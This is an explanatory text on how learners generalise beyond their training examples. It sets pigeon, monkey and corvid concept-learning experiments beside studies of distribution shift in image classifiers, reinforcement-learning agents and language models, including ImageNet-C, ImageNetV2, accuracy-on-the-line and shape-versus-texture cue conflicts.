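In *Symmetry recognition by pigeons*, Delius, Delius and Lee (2017) argue that older computer monitors may have spoiled such experiments. Their pigeons could see a green light flicker at rates up to about 73 hertz, compared with 44 for people, so a screen that looks steady to a person can appear to flicker to a bird. The monitors also drew faint lines at the edges of shapes, which made symmetrical patterns look slightly asymmetrical up close.

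In the new experiment, three pigeons saw pairs of patterns projected from slides and earned food for pecking at the symmetrical one. The paper's methods section gives the training set as 12 patterns of each kind, but its results section gives 24 of each. The experimenters then mixed unrewarded trials of new pairs into the training sessions. They showed each new pair eight times, and a bird passed if it preferred the symmetrical pattern at least five times.

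The birds passed 66 of 84 tests, or 79%. A bird choosing at random would pass, by getting five or more out of eight right, only about 36% of the time. In two series of tests, the experimenters also gave unrewarded trials with familiar pairs. The birds passed 18 of 24 tests with familiar pairs and 19 of 24 with new ones, so there was no sign that they did worse on new pairs.

Delius and colleagues caution that pigeons could easily have learned the training patterns by rote. They also discuss an objection to the 1982 experiment, in which a code on the slides set which response the equipment rewarded. If the code produced a faint mark visible to the pigeons, they could have used it and ignored the patterns. The researchers reversed the code in one test series of the new experiment and found no drop in performance, which answers the objection for that experiment but not for the 1982 one.

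Another weakness of the new experiment is that it had no group rewarded for choosing asymmetrical patterns, so it can't rule out that pigeons just like symmetrical ones. Delius and colleagues had planned to include such a group, but the laboratory closed before they could. The 1982 study did include birds rewarded for asymmetry, and they too chose new patterns in line with their training.

### Enlarging the training set

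Anthony Wright, Jeffrey Katz and colleagues varied the size of the training set. Their animals saw two pictures, one above the other, and a white rectangle. The correct response was to touch or peck the lower picture if the two pictures were identical, and the rectangle if they differed. The task suits this design because the correct response depends on how the pictures compare, so it cannot be determined from either picture alone.

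*Same/different concept learning by primates and birds* (Wright, Kelly and Katz, 2021) reviews experiments in which two primate and three bird species learned a same/different task with pairs of pictures. Training began with eight pictures, which make 64 possible pairs. Once an animal had learned these, the experimenters tested it with new pictures, then doubled the training set and repeated the cycle, with sets of up to 1,024 pictures. They used each test picture only once and chose pictures that looked unlike the training pictures and each other.

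The table combines results from Wright and Kelly's *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning* (2017) with magpie results from *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017). The last column gives the first set size at which the animals did as well with new pictures as with trained ones.

| Species | New pictures after training on 8 | Set size that closed the gap |
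|---|---|---|
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | Chance (50%) | 128 |
| Pigeons | Chance (50%) | 256 |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% correct | 128 |
| Black-billed magpies | Above chance | 128 |

Monkeys and pigeons needed 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures, and apparently learned nothing they could apply to new ones. After that, they improved gradually. In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2015), accuracy on new pictures rose by about the same amount each time the set doubled. Because the sets doubled, a figure of 128 means that the gap closed somewhere between 64 and 128 pictures.

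Memorising pairs becomes less practical as the set of pictures grows, since 128 pictures make 16,384 possible pairs and 1,024 make more than a million. Similarity to the training pictures doesn't explain the results well either, because the animals' accuracy with new pictures had little or no correlation with how similar people judged them to be to the training pictures. This is fairly good evidence that the animals were comparing the two pictures in front of them, although it assumes that birds and monkeys see similarity roughly as people do.

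The pigeons' figure of 256 partly reflects the size of their first training set. Nakamura, Wright and colleagues (2009), in *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, began training with 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures instead of eight. Birds that began with 64 or 1,024 did as well with new pictures as with trained ones. Starting with eight had apparently taught the earlier birds a habit tied to particular pictures, which hindered them after the set had grown.

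Nakamura and colleagues conclude that, without this handicap, pigeons generalise as well as monkeys at the same set sizes. But this comparison can't show that the two are equal, because the monkeys had also started with eight pictures and might have done better if they had started with 64.

Some animals need far fewer examples. Newly hatched ducklings learn to follow a moving object, normally their mother, which is called imprinting. Wright and Kelly describe an experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik, who let ducklings watch one pair of moving objects for 25 minutes. The two objects were identical for some ducklings and different for others. The ducklings then preferred to follow new pairs with the same relation. Since one pair was enough, learning the idea of "same" doesn't require 128 examples, the number that the other animals needed when they were rewarded for correct choices.

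### When new colours look like old ones

Matching experiments show how easily a test can use items that the experimenter considers new but the animal does not. As in Wright and Cumming's colour experiment, the pigeon earns food by pecking the side key that matches the centre key, called the sample. In one experiment, pigeons learned this with red and green and then did reasonably well with yellow and blue. They seemed to have learned to choose whatever matched.

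Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, point out that pigeons tend to treat yellow like red and blue like green. A bird that had learned only "if the centre is red, peck red" could therefore respond to yellow as if it were red and get the right answer without any idea of matching. One of the experimenters later accepted, in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, that this kind of generalisation may have played a role.

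In a follow-up experiment, pigeons trained with shapes did well when they switched to red and green. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* calls this more convincing, because a colour can't resemble a circle or a cross the way another shape can. Colombo and Scarf are unconvinced, because pigeons learn to match red and green very quickly even without earlier training, so the training with shapes may have had nothing to do with the result. An experiment can rule this out by scoring the first few trials with the new items, or by including untrained birds for comparison.

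*Macphail (1987) Revisited* notes that pigeons tend to be afraid of new things, so their accuracy may drop at first when tested with new stimuli, even if they have learned to match.

The training procedure can affect generalisation more than the number of examples does. Wright trained pigeons to match cartoons of an apple, a duck and a bunch of grapes. The three cartoons make 12 different displays, and he trained each bird on only six. Birds that had to peck the sample at most once failed even on the other six displays, which contained the same cartoons, because they had memorised whole displays. Birds that had to peck the sample 20 times before the side keys lit up matched completely new cartoons as well as the trained ones. In an earlier experiment that required a single peck, pigeons could match new pictures after training on 152 pictures but not after training on two.

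Colombo and Scarf add that, even with the 20 pecks, pigeons in another experiment transferred to new items after training on three items but not after training on two. Transfer also depended on the type of new items. Both pigeons and monkeys did well when these were a colour and a shape, but poorly when they were two shapes, so the conclusion of an experimenter who used only one of these tests could have depended on which one it was.

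### How many levels does a game-playing agent need?

Karl Cobbe and colleagues ran a similar experiment with neural networks in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Reinforcement learning is training by trial, error and reward. Researchers at the time often tested game-playing agents on the same games and levels used in training, so an agent could get a high score by memorising what to do at each point.

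Cobbe's group built CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent earns a reward for getting past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far end of the level. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could test agents on new levels from the same source. They trained agents on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. With fewer than about 4,000 training levels, agents did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even with 16,000.

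In 2020, the group published Procgen, a collection of 16 games with generated levels. Agents trained on small sets of levels did much worse on new levels in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. In many games, once the set was past a certain size, enlarging it also improved scores on the training levels themselves. This would be surprising if agents were only memorising, since more levels should be harder to memorise. The researchers suggested that a varied set contains easier levels that help the agent learn harder ones.

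The agents' 10,000 levels and the monkeys' 128 pictures are not comparable, so the difference doesn't show that networks generalise much worse than monkeys. Each level contains many situations, and 128 pictures make thousands of pairs. A monkey also has years of experience with objects before its first trial, while these agents started with random weights.

### More examples or more varied ones?

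When experimenters double a set of pictures, the animal usually gets more training and sees more kinds of picture as well as more pictures. To isolate the effect of extra training, Katz and Wright kept a control group of pigeons practising on the original eight pictures while other birds moved on to larger sets, and tested both groups at the same points. The control birds never transferred to new pictures, so extra practice alone doesn't explain the other birds' success.

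This control doesn't separate the number of pictures from their variety. The experimenters chose the pictures to look very different from each other. If they had used 128 photographs of apples, the animals would have seen just as many pictures, but might have learned to compare only apples, as the size principle would predict.

Researchers can separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their variety more cleanly in language models, by inventing the tasks. In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), Zhang, Wang and Charton trained models to follow instructions for replacing one piece of a string of letters with another. They varied the number of different instructions and the number of examples of each. The models learned to follow new instructions once they had trained on enough different ones, even with very few examples of each, and extra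 examples did not make up for having too few instructions.

More training on a limited set of tasks can make generalisation worse. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on sequences produced by a fixed number of tasks. A network could predict the next item by matching the sequence to a trained task, or by working out the pattern from the sequence itself, which would also work for new tasks. In some conditions, networks used the general method first and shifted to the memorised one as training continued. This shift took longer when there were more tasks.

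Similarly, long practice with eight pictures may have prevented the control pigeons from learning to compare. However, both language experiments used artificial tasks. They show that variety can matter more than quantity, but not how much variety a chatbot's training needs or which differences between texts count as variety.

### Inputs unlike any of the examples

In most of these experiments, the new items came from the same source as the old ones. Herrnstein and colleagues used the same photographer for both, and Cobbe's group used the same program. The tests were therefore in-distribution, and a gap of zero between scores on old and new items means the learner can handle more items of the kind it trained on. It does not show how a pigeon would respond to a pencil drawing of a tree, or how an agent would play a level with a new kind of obstacle. A larger training set can help in such cases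 only if it happens to teach the learner something that still applies to them.

By the end of the experiment, Delius's three pigeons had trained on 52 white-on-black patterns and could handle new ones, including some whose line of symmetry ran at an unfamiliar angle. The experimenters then showed them six pairs of coloured patterns. Only the colours were new, and symmetry was as good a guide as before, but the birds passed just 9 of 18 tests. The experimenters left these tests out of the 78%.

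After some training, the birds' performance recovered on patterns in a single colour but remained poor on patterns in three colours. They often refused to peck the symmetrical ones and sometimes came to prefer the asymmetrical ones. Delius and colleagues suggest that these patterns may have reminded the pigeons of wasps.

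## Testing classifiers on shifted data

Like Delius's pigeons with coloured patterns, image classifiers can lose accuracy on photographs that are blurred or come from another camera or country. To measure the loss, researchers test a classifier on pictures that differ from its training data in a chosen way, without changing the correct labels. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, is still labelled "dog". They then compare the score with the classifier's accuracy on in-distribution pictures.

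Researchers create shifted test sets by corrupting the images in an existing test set, by collecting a new set with the original procedure, or by using data from different places and times.

### Damaged pictures

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) damaged the standard test photographs for ImageNet classifiers. Their test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption, including random noise, motion blur, fog, frost and compression artefacts. Each kind comes in five strengths, from negligible to severe. This resembles the graded series in the pigeon experiments, with the undamaged photograph in place of the trained colour.

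Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each network's error rate on a corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network. If AlexNet mislabels 80% of foggy pictures, averaged over the five strengths of fog, and a newer network mislabels 60%, the newer network's corruption error for fog is 60/80, or 75%. The overall corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions, so AlexNet's is 100% by definition. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network, had an overall corruption error of 77%.

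Much of that improvement comes from ResNet-50 making fewer mistakes even on clean pictures (24% against AlexNet's 44%). If the newer network in the fog example were ResNet-50, fog would raise both networks' error rates by 36 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also compared how much the error rates rose. ResNet-50 scored 105 on that measure, meaning corruption reduced its accuracy slightly more than AlexNet's. Some larger networks did better, including ResNeXt-101, which scored 80.

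Hendrycks and Dietterich cite an experiment by Dodge and Karam in which people handled noisy and blurred pictures better than networks of the time, even after the networks had been fine-tuned on such pictures. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning a network on one kind of blur does not prepare it for other kinds. They therefore discourage researchers from training on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because a network trained on them could score well without handling other corruptions any better.

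Li, Klein and colleagues found in *LAION-C* (2025) that scores on ImageNet-C have levelled off among the stronger networks. A high score may no longer show that a network can handle unfamiliar distortions, because many newer networks have trained on web pictures that already include noise and blur.

### The old recipe repeated

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 unaltered photographs, and tried to avoid any shift from the original data. They took photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They then paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed each category, using the original instructions.

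Every network did worse on the new test set, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, and AlexNet's fell from 57% to 44%. With 10,000 photographs, chance could explain a difference of only about one point.

The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new test set than the older ones did. They should have lost the most if years of choosing designs by their scores on the old test set had favoured those that happened to suit its pictures. Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Recht and colleagues point out that reusing the old test set could still have inflated every network's score on it by the same amount.

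The researchers' explanation is that the new pictures were slightly harder, perhaps because the workers chose them a little differently. To see how much these choices matter, the researchers built two more test sets from the same pool of photographs.

| Test set | Average share of workers who picked each picture | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Pictures that at least 70% of workers had picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
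| Pictures that the most workers had picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varies by 14 points between the three sets, even though all of them have correct labels. That is about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks (the standard design for images at the time) that were clearly better than AlexNet. Workers had picked the original test pictures only 71% of the time, but networks classified those pictures more accurately than the ones in ImageNetV2. The share of workers who pick a picture therefore does not fully measure how hard it is for a network to classify.

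Recht and colleagues also followed the original procedure to make a new test set for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and found that the networks' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points. People were about as accurate on the new pictures as on the old ones, so whatever made the new ones harder seems to have affected only the networks.

### New places and times

WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts like those a classifier would meet in practical use. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used three of them. In iWildCam, a network learns to identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras and is tested on photographs from cameras in other locations, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. FMoW contains satellite images, with those from 2002 to 2013 used for training and those from 2016 to 2018 for testing. In Camelyon17, a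 network learns to detect tumours in images of tissue and is tested on images from a hospital that supplied no training images and may stain and photograph its samples differently.

These tests are closer to real use than tests with artificial fog, but it is harder to tell why a classifier fails them. A new camera changes the angle, the light and the background all at once, and perhaps which animals walk past.

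### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on unshifted data. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line after the researchers rescaled both axes with the probit transform.

The probit transform converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the point with a fraction p of the curve's area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, because half the area lies below the mean. An accuracy of 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. The transform stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where one percentage point is a large proportional change. For example, going from 98% to 99% halves the errors.

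The line is then

z_out = α + β·z_in,

where z_in is the transformed ordinary accuracy and z_out is the transformed accuracy on shifted data. The table works this out for an invented shift with α = −0.5 and β = 0.6.

| Ordinary accuracy | z_in | z_out | Accuracy on shifted data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.5 | 31% | 19 points |
| 84% | 1 | 0.1 | 54% | 30 points |
| 97.7% | 2 | 0.7 | 76% | 22 points |
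| 99.9% | 3.1 | 1.4 | 91% | 9 points |

The drop grows and then shrinks, although all four models are on the same line. A smaller drop is therefore weak evidence that a model is especially good at handling the shift, since it may only be more accurate in general.

A straight line relating models' accuracy on the original test set to their accuracy on the shifted one accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on ImageNetV2, and 98.4% of the variation on the satellite images. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data from the same source moved it only along the line. Even methods much older than neural networks, such as giving each picture the label of the most similar training picture, fell on the same line as neural networks for a repeat of CIFAR-10.

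Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that each picture has a difficulty τ and each network a skill s, and that the network labels the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the network's accuracy on the whole set, after the probit transform, is

z = (s − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

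On both test sets, z rises in a straight line with skill, so a network's z on one set is a straight-line function of its z on the other. The line in the table would arise, for example, if difficulty had a standard deviation of 1 in the ordinary test and 2.1 in the shifted one, and its mean were 1.2 higher there. Recht and colleagues don't claim that this is the true explanation. The model makes the strong assumption that the same pictures are difficult for every network.

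### Models that leave the line

Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 pictures greatly weakened the pattern, and the best-fitting line accounted for only 44% of the variation. Neighbouring pixels in ordinary pictures tend to be similar, but this noise changed each pixel independently. When Miller and colleagues used noise that varied across pixels in the same way as the pictures, the line accounted for 93%.

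For the tissue images, there was no clear linear relationship between a model's ordinary accuracy and its accuracy at the new hospital. Among models with an ordinary accuracy of 95%, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the spread. Ordinary accuracy was therefore a very poor predictor of how a tumour detector would perform elsewhere.

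The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data can also depart from a straight line when the training data contain a misleading shortcut, such as a background that usually goes with one label. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relation stayed curved after the probit transform in datasets with such shortcuts and became straight in datasets without them. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also found curved relations on several benchmarks, including one with altered backgrounds. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the slope negative, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse on shifted data.

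A model above the line does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts, and researchers call the difference its effective robustness. In the invented example, a model with 84% ordinary accuracy and 65% on shifted data is 11 points above the line. Miller and colleagues found real cases by testing ImageNet-trained networks on CIFAR-10 without further training. These networks lost less accuracy between the old and the repeated CIFAR-10 test than other models with similar scores. CLIP, a network that learns from web pictures and their captions, was slightly above the line. When the researchers fine-tuned ImageNet networks on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, the networks scored higher on both tests but were back on the line.

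Miller and colleagues also prove that a line should appear in a simplified case, provided that the models have learned nothing from training about the direction of the shift. Extra training data can break this condition. A network above the line on a test of foggy pictures may have learned to recognise objects in unfamiliar conditions, or its training data may have included many foggy pictures.

Ordinary accuracy is an even poorer guide when the new task has different categories. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared an older and a newer set of trained weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but they did better in only 37% of comparisons on nine other image datasets. The researchers retrained the last layer for each dataset, so their result shows how reusable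 a network's features are, not how a finished classifier responds to shifted images.

### What is new to a model trained on the web?

ImageNet contains few pictures of falling snow, so snow is a real change for a network trained only on ImageNet. It is much harder to tell what is new to a network trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Li and colleagues searched that collection for the kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. The same foggy photograph can therefore be out-of-distribution for one network and in-distribution for another.

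Li and colleagues cite two studies of look-alikes by Mayilvahanan and colleagues as evidence that tests based on a change of style, such as sketches in place of photographs, overlap with LAION-400M. The overlap alone doesn't show how much a network's score depends on it. One way to find out is to remove the look-alikes from the training set and train again, but any removal relies on some measure of which pictures count as alike.

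Li and colleagues built a test called LAION-C from six distortions that they invented and thought would be rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another redraws it in short, bent vertical lines. The other four shift strips of the picture sideways, cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with small patches of other photographs, or make alternate squares lighter and darker. The test uses 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so random guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

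The study tested 58 vision models and 19 people. Participants saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table gives accuracy averaged over five strengths of each distortion, with the best person and the best listed model for each.

| Distortion | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58% | 54% |
| Vertical lines | 55% | 58% |
| Shifted strips | 79% | 78% |
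| Lighter and darker squares | 63% | 99% |
| Geometric shapes | 40% | 81% |
| Patches of other photographs | 36% | 53% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% across the six distortions, while the average person scored 47%. This reverses the older finding that people cope with distorted pictures much better than networks do. Two general-purpose chatbots from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54% and 50%, but much stronger models have appeared since.

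The models may not be recognising objects as people do. At the highest strength, the patches cover about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that models use clues from the visible background. People and models also tended to fail on different pictures. The agreement between their mistakes was no more than about 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

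The evidence that LAION-C is new to these models is reasonable but indirect. Li and colleagues compared the activations that different sets of pictures produce in a CLIP network, and found that LAION-C was further from the web collection than ImageNet-C was (distances of about 70 and 40). They also count the models' lower scores as a sign of novelty, but this is weaker evidence because a familiar kind of damage can still hide most of an object. When they fine-tuned one network on pictures with the same six distortions, its average score rose from 57% to 88%, so familiarity clearly makes a large difference. LAION-C will therefore stop being a test of new inputs if its pictures end up in training sets.

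### Text without typing errors

Researchers can completely control the training data of a small enough model. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (*At the Edge of Understanding*, 2026) trained a small language model on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain essentially no typing errors. The model read text one character at a time, so a misspelling could not also change how the text was divided into pieces. The researchers then misspelled a growing share of the words, with one error in each.

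The researchers analysed the model's internal activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes them as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The number of active features rose almost steadily with the share of misspelt words. When every word contained an error, it was nearly 30% higher than for clean text. This is good evidence that the model's internal response changes gradually as its input gets further from its training. The count alone doesn't measure how much worse the model's predictions became.

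Suresh and colleagues also put errors into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and tested larger models on them. With errors in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82% to 75% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91% to 86% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. These models were almost certainly trained on plenty of misspelt text, so the drops don't measure their response to something new. An error in a technical term could also make a question harder for anyone. Raising the share of misspelt words from 5% to 75% lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy by only another 6 points, so accuracy did not fall in proportion to the number of errors.

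### Does one shifted test predict another?

Researchers often test a model on a single shifted dataset and take a good score as a sign that it would also cope with other shifts. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, checked this with seven language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using up to 128 examples from one of two datasets, and tested it on seven others. Some tests used ordinary material such as science questions, while others used sentences designed to defeat simple tricks, such as relying on shared words.

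A model that is better at the task tends to do better on every test, so the scores rise together even if the shifts have nothing else in common. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during fine-tuning. They used each checkpoint's ordinary accuracy to predict its score on each shifted test, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. For example, checkpoints with 80% ordinary accuracy might usually get 60% on test A and 55% on test B. One of them that gets 66% on A and 59% on B would have differences of +6 and +4 points. The correlation between these differences across checkpoints is called a partial correlation, and it is positive if unusually good results on A tend to come with unusually good results on B.

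The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations were no more consistent in larger models, or in models fine-tuned on one dataset rather than the other.

This is compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, and those differences accounted for most of the variation in accuracy on shifted data. Boglioni and colleagues looked only at the variation that ordinary accuracy did not account for. A line can fit a thousand models almost perfectly and still be of little use for choosing between two with nearly the same ordinary accuracy.

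Their result has limits. They studied one task, had only three training runs per setting, and could not establish whether the test questions had appeared in the models' earlier training data. Successive checkpoints from one run are also very similar, which can produce strong correlations by chance. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore be noise. Even so, the final scores are good reason not to rely on one test. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86% on one shifted test and 50%, no better than guessing, on another.

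### What an average hides

Benchmarks with several parts usually end in a single average, which is useful for comparing models on that particular mixture of shifts but doesn't show which shifts a model handles. In LAION-C, two networks, BEiT-v2-L and a version of ViT-B, averaged 47.7% and 47.1%. BEiT-v2-L got 12% on pictures covered with geometric shapes, compared with 42% for ViT-B. On pictures covered with patches of other photographs, BEiT-v2-L got 44% and ViT-B got 18%.

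The average also depends on how much weight each kind of corruption gets. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy when each kind occurs as often as it does in the world, but their ImageNet-C benchmark weights all 15 kinds equally. Fog should count for more in testing a classifier for a camera on a foggy coast than for one in a warehouse.

The same problem affects the language tests. After fine-tuning on the same data, the largest OLMo2 model averaged 70% over the seven shifted tests and the largest OPT model averaged 64%. On the science questions, though, OPT scored 77% and OLMo2 scored 61%, so someone using the average to choose a model for science questions would have picked the worse one.

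The satellite test avoids part of this problem by scoring each model on the region where it does worst, so good results elsewhere can't offset failures there. But a model could do even worse in a region the researchers didn't include, or in a later year.

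## Separating cues that agreed during training

When a classifier does worse at a new location, experimenters often can't tell which feature of the old pictures it relied on. They can find out by training a learner on two features that always occur together, such as a shape and a colour, and then separating them in the test. Either feature alone is enough for a perfect training score, so the score doesn't show which one the learner uses.

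### Reynolds's two pigeons

In 1961, George Reynolds trained two pigeons with a white triangle on a red background as the rewarded stimulus (S+) and a white circle on a green background as the unrewarded one (S−). Pecking at the triangle on red earned food about every three minutes, at unpredictable times. After six sessions, he tested the pigeons without rewards, showing them the triangle and the circle on black, and the red and the green without any shape. *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años* (Vila and Monroy, 2015) describes this test.

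One bird pecked more at the triangle and the other more at the red. Both pecked at the circle and the green at low rates. The birds had the same training and had learned to respond correctly, but different parts of the S+ controlled their pecking.

Reynolds concluded that a pigeon may attend to only one of several aspects of a stimulus. He defined an animal as attending to a feature if changing or removing that feature alone changes what the animal does.

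If we treat a bird's response as either pecking or not pecking, at least four rules fit Reynolds's training. They differ only on combinations the birds had never seen.

| Rule | Triangle on red | Circle on green | Triangle on green | Circle on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peck at red | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Peck at triangles | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Peck only at a triangle on red | Yes | No | No | No |
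| Peck at anything red or triangular | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Researchers call it underspecification when the training data fit several rules that disagree about new inputs. More training on the same two stimuli can't rule out any of the four rules, because they all give the same answers in the first two columns. Something other than the data must determine which rule the learner adopts.

### What the birds knew but didn't show

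Reynolds tested the parts separately, so a bird may have pecked less at a white triangle on black just because the display was unfamiliar. Vila and Monroy also discuss the bird that pecked at red. It pecked at neither the triangle nor the circle, which could mean that it had ignored shape, or that it knew the difference between the shapes but needed to see red before it would peck.

Later experiments suggest that an unrewarded test can miss some of what an animal has learned. Wilkie and Masson (1976), in *Attention in the pigeon*, used the same triangle, circle and colours. In the unrewarded test, the colours seemed to control the birds' pecking and the shapes did not. Wilkie and Masson then rewarded pecking with food and compared how quickly the birds learned to respond to the separate parts. This second test showed that the birds had also learned about the shapes.

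Kendall and Mills (1979), in another paper titled *Attention in the pigeon*, trained pigeons with a rewarded stimulus (S+) made of a shape on a coloured background. The birds responded most to the combination, less to the colour alone and least to the shape on a dark key. Vila and Monroy report that adding a shape from the unrewarded stimulus (S−) to a rewarded colour reduced pecking, which suggests that the birds had not ignored the shape.

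Reynolds's test shows which cue was enough to produce pecking, but the other cue may still have some influence. The test used only two birds, so it also can't show how common each outcome is. Vila and Monroy say that direct replications have not matched the original results, and that colour usually controlled pecking more strongly.

There is better evidence that identical training can produce different habits. Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, trained six pigeons to sort rings of five coloured circles into two categories. One circle always indicated the correct category. On each trial, three of the other four also indicated the correct category, and one indicated the wrong one. A bird could therefore get every trial right by using the reliable circle or by going with the majority of the other four.

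All six birds reached 90% correct, the fastest in 5 days and the slowest in 36. The experimenters then ran trials in which the reliable circle indicated a different answer from most of the others. The birds followed the reliable circle on 76% of these trials on average, but individual birds behaved quite differently. One followed it on 94% of the trials and did no better than guessing when it was missing. Another followed it on 85% and still scored 60% without it.

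Castro and colleagues estimated how much each circle influenced the birds' choices by fitting those choices with a model in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in Shepard's law. One bird's choices depended only on the reliable circle, while the choices of four others depended on several circles to varying degrees.

The tests may have changed which cues some birds used. At first, two birds concentrated on one of the less reliable circles and never pecked at the reliable one. They started pecking at the reliable circle after their first tests, which included displays where it was the only coloured circle. Any choice earned food on test trials, so the birds weren't learning the correct answers there, but seeing the reliable circle by itself may have drawn their attention to it.

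### Why one cue wins

An animal may respond to only one of two cues that agreed during training because of overshadowing, in which one cue keeps the animal from learning much about the other. For example, a lit key seems to have kept Jenkins and Harrison's pigeons from learning much about a tone. Blocking has a similar effect but comes from earlier training. An animal that already relies on one cue learns less about a second cue that later appears with it.

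In an experiment by vom Saal (1967), pigeons earned food when they heard a tone and saw a pale red key, but not when they heard noise and saw a pale green key. Birds that had already learned to use the colours alone were less influenced by the sounds in a later test.

The error-correcting networks described earlier can produce both effects. Suppose a network's response to a red triangle is the sum of a weight for red and a weight for the triangle, and the correct response is 1. Red is more noticeable, so on each trial its weight changes by 0.2 times the error, while the triangle's changes by 0.05 times the error. If both weights start at zero, red's grows four times as fast, and learning stops when red's weight reaches 0.8 and the triangle's reaches 0.2. Red has then overshadowed the triangle, which produces only a fifth of the full response when shown alone.

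Now suppose the network first trains on red alone until red's weight is 1. When the triangle then appears with red, the response is already correct, so there is no error and the triangle's weight stays at zero, an effect called blocking.

Any two weights that add up to 1 give perfect training performance in this example. The pair the network reaches depends on their starting values and how fast each one changes. For an animal, the equivalents might be its earlier experience and how noticeable it finds each cue, and both could differ between two pigeons in the same experiment.

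A cue can also lose control over an animal's behaviour after the animal has learned to use it. *Attention Shifts in a Maintained Discrimination* (1969) describes pigeons that earned food at only one combination of a coloured light and a sound. The experimenters then kept either the light or the sound at its rewarded value while the other continued to vary. In later tests, the constant cue had lost much of its control over pecking. It no longer helped the birds tell when food was available, because it was also present when food was unavailable.

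Small changes to the cues can reverse the outcome in people too. Vila and Monroy asked four students to escape from a virtual Maya temple by finding a hidden spot inside a triangle. The spot was in the right-angled corner, next to a purple symbol. When the researchers tested the cues separately, all four students relied more on the symbol than on the triangle's geometry. In a second experiment, the colours of the symbols were changed, and the geometry had more influence.

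### Shape against texture

In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture nearly always agree, since a cat's outline comes with a cat's fur. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to see which cue image classifiers use.

In a simpler test, the researchers removed the texture by using black silhouettes and outline drawings. The networks did much worse than people. But the networks had trained on photographs, so they might have failed because these kinds of images were unfamiliar.

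The main test therefore used style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and gives it the surface appearance of another. Geirhos and colleagues combined pictures of objects with pictures of textures to make 1,280 images in 16 categories. One image had the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin. All four networks had correctly classified the original object and texture pictures, so they could recognise either cue when the other did not conflict with it.

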